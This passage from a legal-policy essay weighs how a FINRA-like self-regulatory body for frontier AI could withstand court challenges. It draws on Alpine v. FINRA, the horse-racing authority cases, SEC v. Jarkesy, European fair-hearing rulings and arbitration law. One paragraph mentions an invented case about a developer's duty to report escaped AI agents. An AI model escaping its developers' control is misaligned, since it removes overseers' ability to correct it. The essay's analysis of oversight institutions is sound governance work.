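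Alpine relied on this doctrine. In April 2023, while its first appeal was still pending, FINRA accused it of violating a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and tried to expel it through a fast procedure, under which the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that this was probably unconstitutional and blocked any expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it. The court let the fast hearing go ahead, though Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the hearing too.

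FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews such expulsions first. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's wider challenge, finding that FINRA is a private body under the SEC's control. She did not decide Alpine's claim that it was entitled to a jury, because only an appeals court could hear it (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

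Horse racing has produced similar cases. In 2020 Congress created a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to write and enforce racing's safety rules. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the rules, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change them. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but rejected the enforcement, because the authority could investigate, search premises and seek fines on its own, and the FTC reviewed the result only at the end. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits disagreed, partly because the FTC could use its new power over the rules to control enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth and Eighth Circuits to reconsider in light of its ruling upholding the government's use of a private company to help run a telephone subsidy.

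The right to a jury is a separate problem. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not fine a hedge fund manager for fraud in its own tribunal, because he was entitled to a jury in a federal court. Fraud is an old common-law wrong, and courts of law traditionally imposed fines as punishment. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let the government impose workplace-safety fines without a jury because Congress had created duties unknown to the common law.

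A duty to report escaped agents seems more like the rules in *Atlas Roofing*, while a charge that a developer lied about its safety record is closer to fraud. An AI statute could send charges of deception to court and leave technical breaches to the panel. This split would be awkward in the invented case because the staff might allege both, but the panel could decide whether the developer had failed to report and leave any fraud claim to a jury.

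It is unsettled whether *Jarkesy* applies to FINRA. Eric Smith, the owner of a holding company whose brokerage belonged to FINRA, challenged his lifetime ban. The Sixth Circuit ruled against him in March 2026 because he had not raised his jury claim before the SEC, but the majority suggested that he might otherwise have won. Judge Eric Murphy added that brokers could once choose whether to join a self-regulatory body, and that since 1983 Congress has in effect made them give up a jury to work. In October, a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

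Critics conclude that Congress should not copy FINRA at all. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, an essay for the Washington Legal Foundation, Morgan (2026) argues that people who enforce federal law exercise executive power, so the Constitution requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint them, but FINRA appoints its own enforcers. Morgan also objects to a board that the president cannot remove, which Thomas counts as a main advantage of his design.

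Defenders reply that a private body may do a great deal if the government makes the important decisions. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, proposes letting an AI body test models and investigate failures, with a federal agency reviewing serious penalties before they take effect. Membership would be voluntary at first, and any compulsory scheme would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Frazier also wants the government to control coercive decisions, but says that the body becomes slower as the agency has to approve more, and speed was a main reason for having one. He would split the work among specialised bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field.

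The courts have mostly sided with the defenders so far, but the disputes in *Alpine* and the racing cases make it fairly clear that the SRO should not issue emergency suspensions on its own authority. It should take the evidence to the supervising agency, which would keep an official available to decide within 48 hours. The official would also see the evidence early, which might save time if the case returned to the agency on appeal, though the agency should then assign the appeal to somebody else.

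### Europe's second hearing

The European Court of Human Rights tolerates a flawed professional tribunal if a proper court can correct its decisions. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), two doctors challenged penalties from their professional association, one for issuing improper sick notes and the other for giving press interviews that the association regarded as advertising. The Court accepted that the association's appeal body was half doctors and half judges. But the body sat in private, and Belgium's highest court could review only points of law. The Court held that the doctors should have had a public hearing either before the professional body or before a court with "full jurisdiction", which can decide both the facts and the law.

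*Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v. Portugal* (2018) shows what full jurisdiction requires. A judicial disciplinary council had suspended a Portuguese judge for 240 days, partly for allegedly calling an inspector a liar. She denied it, so the case depended on which of them to believe. Portugal's Supreme Court refused her a hearing and checked only whether the council's view of the facts was reasonable. The European Court found this insufficient for a serious penalty that depended on disputed facts and credibility.

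By this standard, the American route would be weak. The SEC can reconsider the facts but is not a court, and the appeals court accepts the SEC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. A court with full jurisdiction could hear the complaining employee in person and order the developer to hand over missing logs, so it would also help with errors caused by a bad record. The drawback is the cost and delay of a second trial. An AI statute could allow one only for suspensions and expulsions, and only on findings that the losing side specifically disputes.

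The European rule also covers some private tribunals. The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept sports arbitration in order to compete. In 2018 the European Court held that she had not freely given up her rights, and that the arbitrators should have granted her request for a public hearing.

### A body with no agency above it

SAFA's founders plan to start without a supervising agency, so a developer that lost a hearing would have nobody in government to appeal to. It could resign from SAFA, or sue for breach of contract if SAFA had not followed its own rules. American courts generally make private associations follow their own rules but are reluctant to overrule their judgment.

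Developers based in California, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, may have a better claim. California's courts require fair procedure from private bodies that control something important to a person's livelihood. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a society that had rejected a dentist's application without letting him respond. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), it held that an insurer with enough market power owed doctors fair procedure even if its contract let it drop them without giving a reason. The rule might cover a safety certificate that customers insisted on, though no court appears to have applied it to anything similar.

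SAFA might instead require members to accept arbitration. Courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, obvious bias or a refusal to hear important evidence. An ordinary mistake about the facts isn't enough, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the parties can't agree to broader court review. The losing side has only three months to ask a court to overturn the decision. If a developer won by hiding logs and the logs were found in the fourth month, the decision would probably stand. The membership agreement should therefore allow an appeal to a second set of arbitrators, and let a case be reopened when someone has concealed evidence.

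As *Silver* and later cases showed, a developer could also bring an antitrust claim if it needed the certificate to compete. Thomas's interim plan would weaken that remedy by exempting the body from antitrust liability. The government could also buy only from developers that follow the body's standards. A certificate would then be worth more, and a developer that unfairly lost one would have less chance of getting it back. Any antitrust exemption should depend on the body offering an independent appeal.

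The complainant has even less recourse. The employee in the invented case is not a party to SAFA's membership agreement and could not force SAFA to reopen an acquittal. She might sue her employer for retaliation, and the owner of a damaged system might sue the developer for its losses, but neither lawsuit would make SAFA reconsider. She could also tell the FTC that the developer's public safety claims were deceptive, or report a breach of SB 53 to California's attorney general.

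American advertising has a voluntary system that makes some use of this. A body run by BBB National Programs reviews disputed advertisements. An advertiser that loses can appeal to a panel of five, most of them from the advertising industry, but a competitor that complained needs the chair's permission to appeal. If the advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, the body refers the case to the FTC. SAFA could adopt the referral without the unequal right of appeal. Members would have to agree in advance that the whole case file, including the run logs, goes to the government with the referral.
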